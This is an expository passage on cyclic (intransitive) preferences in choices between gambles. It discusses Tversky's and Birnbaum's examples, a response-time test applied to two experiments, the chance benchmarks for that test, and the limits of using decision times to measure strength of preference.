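Tversky's gambles show how a person could have a real cycle and no doubts. Each offered a chance of one prize and otherwise paid nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
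| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

Suppose someone takes the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by only 1 or 2 in 24, and the better chance when they differ by more. They will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, each time accepting a slightly lower chance of winning for a slightly larger prize. But they will also choose e over a, because the small differences they ignored add up to 4 in 24.

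This person looks extremely inconsistent. Of the ten possible sets of three gambles, five contain a cycle, which is the most that five options allow. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would average 2.5 cycles. The person's Houtman-Maks score is 3 out of ten choices. Yet if they saw all ten pairs again, they would give the same ten answers.

They could also answer quickly, because the rule needs at most two simple comparisons and no weighing of money against probability. They might slow down only when a difference is close to their cutoff. In the drift-diffusion model, such a person has a strong drift on every pair, but the directions do not fit a ranking. With the threshold and noise both set to 1, they compare with an indecisive person as follows:

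| Three pairs that can form a cycle | Cyclic preference (drift of 2 on each pair) | No preference (zero drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cycle | 95% | 25% |
| Chance of reversing a repeated choice | 4% | 50% |
| Mean decision time | 0.48 | 1.00 |

So people can choose inconsistently without being ambivalent. People who follow such a rule would weaken the link between slow and inconsistent choices, as would people who randomize on purpose.

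Always picking the gamble more likely to pay more can also produce a cycle. Birnbaum describes three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes: X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who follows the rule will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

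It is less clear whether we should call the result a preference, because someone may apply a rule firmly and still dislike the choices it leads to. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people usually removed their violations of transitivity once they saw them.

### Evidence from two experiments

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their method to two existing experiments with gambles much like Tversky's. Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) had 30 people in a brain scanner choose one gamble from each of ten pairs, 20 times per pair. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) had 60 people choose from 20 pairs, 12 times per pair in each of four conditions, which varied how the gambles looked on the screen and whether there was a four-second time limit. Choices took about 1.5 seconds on average in the scanner experiment, and about 2 seconds in the other experiment without the time limit.

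The researchers looked at every loop, a series of three or more gambles that leads back to the first. They counted a pair as fast if a person's average time on it was below that person's median time over all decisions. If noise caused the cycles, we would expect most to include at least one slow, close decision.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loops where majority choices formed a cycle | 21% | 15% |
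| Share of those cycles with only fast pairs | 54% | 90% |
| Pairs where the theorem revealed a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops where it revealed every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops with a cyclic preference | 19% | 14% |

An earlier version of the paper, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), gives the same figures of 19 and 14 percent. In the scanner experiment, the share ranged from zero to 50 percent across participants, and half of them had a share of about 9 percent or less.

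### How much of this could be chance

If half of a person's pairs were fast and speed were unrelated to cycles, all three pairs in a three-item cycle would be fast one time in eight, and all the pairs in a longer cycle even less often. The 54 and 90 percent in the table are far higher.

However, one in eight is probably too low a benchmark for the scanner experiment, because more than half of the pairs there were probably fast. Cycles with only fast pairs made up 13.9 percent of all loops, which is more than one in eight even before counting transitive loops that were fast throughout. If 80 percent of pairs were fast, about half of all three-pair loops would be fast throughout by chance. For 90 percent of loops to be fast throughout by chance, about 97 percent of pairs would have to be fast. Transitive loops would be the fairest comparison, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not report how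 many of those were fast throughout.

The shares of cyclic preferences also need a benchmark, because the theorem concerns a person's true choice shares and response times, and 12 or 20 showings give only rough estimates of these. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times and then check the condition as if the estimates were exact.

Suppose someone chooses by coin toss every time they see a pair of options, and their response times are unrelated to their choices. If we order 20 of their choices from fastest to slowest and keep a running count, there is a 35 percent chance that one option never falls behind the other. With 12 choices, the chance is 45 percent. The test would therefore often indicate a preference where none exists, although smoothing the times would change these figures somewhat.

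Those false preferences would also form cycles. If the test reveals a preference on every pair in a loop, and each is equally likely to point either way, the loop is cyclic 25 percent of the time with three gambles, 12.5 percent with four and 6 percent with five. The observed 19 and 14 percent fall within this range. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that majority cycles were about as common across all loops as cyclic preferences were across the loops where they could reveal every preference. Coin tossing would produce the same similarity, though they take it as a hint that many of the remaining cycles are also real.

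The evidence for a single cycle can be weak, as one participant in the scanner experiment shows. This person chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 13 of 20 trials, and the $425 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 18 of 20. They then chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 12 of 20. All three pairs met the condition, so the researchers count this as a real cycle. But someone with no preference between the $450 and $400 gambles would have about a one in four chance of choosing the $450 gamble at least 12 times out of 20.

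### Small trade-offs that do not add up

The kinds of cycle people produced are better evidence than the overall shares, because coin tossing would not favour one kind over another. In the scanner experiment, one of the most common cycles was the one people would produce if they ignored small differences in probability. They chose $500 over $475, $475 over $450 and $450 over $425, each time accepting a chance of winning that was 3 percentage points lower. But they chose the $425 gamble over the $500 one, for a chance that was 9 points higher. Of the 18 people for whom the test revealed all four preferences, 12 had this cycle. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, we would expect about one. The researchers picked out this cycle because it was common, which exaggerates the contrast, but luck alone is unlikely to explain so many.

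The most common cycle in the other experiment ran the opposite way. People twice gave up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1-in-24 chance of winning. They then reversed both steps at once, accepting a chance of winning that was 2 in 24 lower for a prize $2.54 larger. We would expect this from people who ignore small differences in the prize and notice only large ones. The ten most common cycles in that experiment all came from the set of gambles whose neighbouring prizes were $1.27 apart, rather than the set where they were $3.13 to $4.96 apart.

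Closely spaced gambles would also produce more noise, so this difference between the sets is not by itself evidence for real cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that their test has removed the noise, but with so few showings it can remove only some of it.

### Whether response times measure strength of preference

The theorem also assumes that response time relates to strength of preference in the same way for both options in a pair, as Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) point out in *Time is Knowledge*. Choosing x must take as long as choosing y when the preferences are equally strong. This could fail if, for example, people read the prize before the probability and so choose the option with the larger prize sooner.

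Benkert and colleagues show how to adjust for such a difference. In the case with slow y choices, suppose that a y choice takes three times as long as an x choice of the same strength. The fair comparison is then between the 10 x choices made within 1 second and the 20 y choices made within 3 seconds, so a case that seemed to reveal a preference for x becomes inconclusive. An analyst who is unsure how large the difference is can try several adjustments and accept only preferences that hold under all of them.

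The test can also give the wrong result when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the earlier example of such a problem, the less cautious person chose the wrong answer 66 percent of the time, usually quickly. The test would show a preference for that answer, although the evidence favours the other one.

Such a bias is less likely to create a false cycle. Suppose a person always starts by leaning towards the larger prize. Prizes have a fixed order, so any cycle must include at least one choice of the smaller prize over the larger. On that pair, the initial lean would produce some very fast choices of the larger prize, so the condition should fail. With only 12 or 20 showings, though, those fast choices might not appear.

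Differences in complexity matter more when we compare times across pairs. Benkert and colleagues cite Tversky's example of choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar, which is quick because the choice is simple, not because the dollar matters much. People may also give up quickly on very hard choices, as Gonçalves's model predicts, so some of the cycles with only fast pairs could be guesses. The theorem avoids part of this problem because it compares times only within a pair.

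### When people change during the experiment

People speed up with practice, so the same strength of preference can produce a slow choice early in a session and a fast one later. Suppose someone chooses between x and y 100 times, preferring y with a strength of 3 the first 30 times and x with a strength of 1 the next 70. On average they prefer y, by 0.2. But if they chose y slowly only because the task was new, their preference for y will look weaker than their preference for x, and the test will reveal a preference for x.

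Alós-Ferrer and colleagues split the sessions in half to check whether their results depended on inattention. Cyclic preferences made up 12 percent of the loops they could classify in the first half of the scanner experiment and 15 percent in the second. In the other experiment, the figures were 20 and 19 percent. Neither difference was significant, so practice does not seem to create or remove many cycles. These averages do not show whether the same people repeated the same cycles.

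Birnbaum uses repetition to separate errors from changes of mind. He assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a short session, so if they answer the same pair differently, one of the answers must be an error. If someone changes their answer 18 percent of the time within a session, the earlier formula for reversals, 2P(1 − P), gives an error rate P of 10 percent. Changes between sessions that errors cannot explain suggest that the person's preferences have shifted.

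The method also uses whole patterns of choices instead of the share of choices within each pair. A person with a stable ranking of three options and a 10 percent error rate has at most about a 0.7 percent chance of producing a particular cycle twice in one session. Someone who really has that cyclic preference and makes errors at the same rate has about a 53 percent chance.

Birnbaum tested 22 people on gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to provoke cycles. Each person saw every pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's choices fitted transitive preferences, but seven showed significant evidence of a cyclic preference at least part of the time. Fourteen showed signs that their preferences had changed. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions further apart.

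Those changes are a problem for anyone who treats repeated choices as independent draws from one fixed distribution, including analysts who pool response times from a long experiment. They also mean that the response-time test can miss real cycles, because it never reveals a preference for an option that the person chose less than half the time. If someone switches between a cycle and its opposite, their majority choices may not form a cycle.

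Even so, the two approaches agree more than they appear to. Birnbaum attributes many apparent violations to error or changing preferences, but still finds real cycles in a minority of people. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter's (2015) reanalysis of the scanner experiment, in which models that allow cycles best described 7 of the 30 participants. Ranyard and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same experiment and found that a model of this kind fitted 14 of the 30 well. The number of people found to have cycles depends heavily on the method, and all of these experiments used gambles chosen because they might produce cycles.

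### What else response times can reveal

Benkert and colleagues have since worked out more generally what response times can identify. They consider a conclusion safe if it holds under every way of converting times into strengths that the analyst considers possible. When y choices are slow, it is safe to conclude that there is a preference for x, but not how large it is, because its size depends on whether the fastest choices have a strength of 4 or 20.

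Benkert and colleagues also tested the approach in an experiment on Covid-19 vaccination, where they could check the answer. Some people saw a form with vaccination already selected, others saw one with "no appointment" already selected, and a third group had to choose without a default. The shares declining vaccination were 30.3, 34.2 and 33.5 percent, respectively. The researchers predicted 33.8 percent for the third group using only the choices and response times of the first two. Averaging the first two shares would have given 32.3 percent.

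The prediction was very close, but some of that was luck. When the researchers drew 5,000 new samples from the two groups with defaults, the response-time method beat both alternatives in only 57 percent of them. The experiment supports the idea that faster answers reflect stronger preferences. But it compared groups of people who each answered once, so it does not test whether one person's response times stay comparable over hundreds of choices, as the search for cycles requires.
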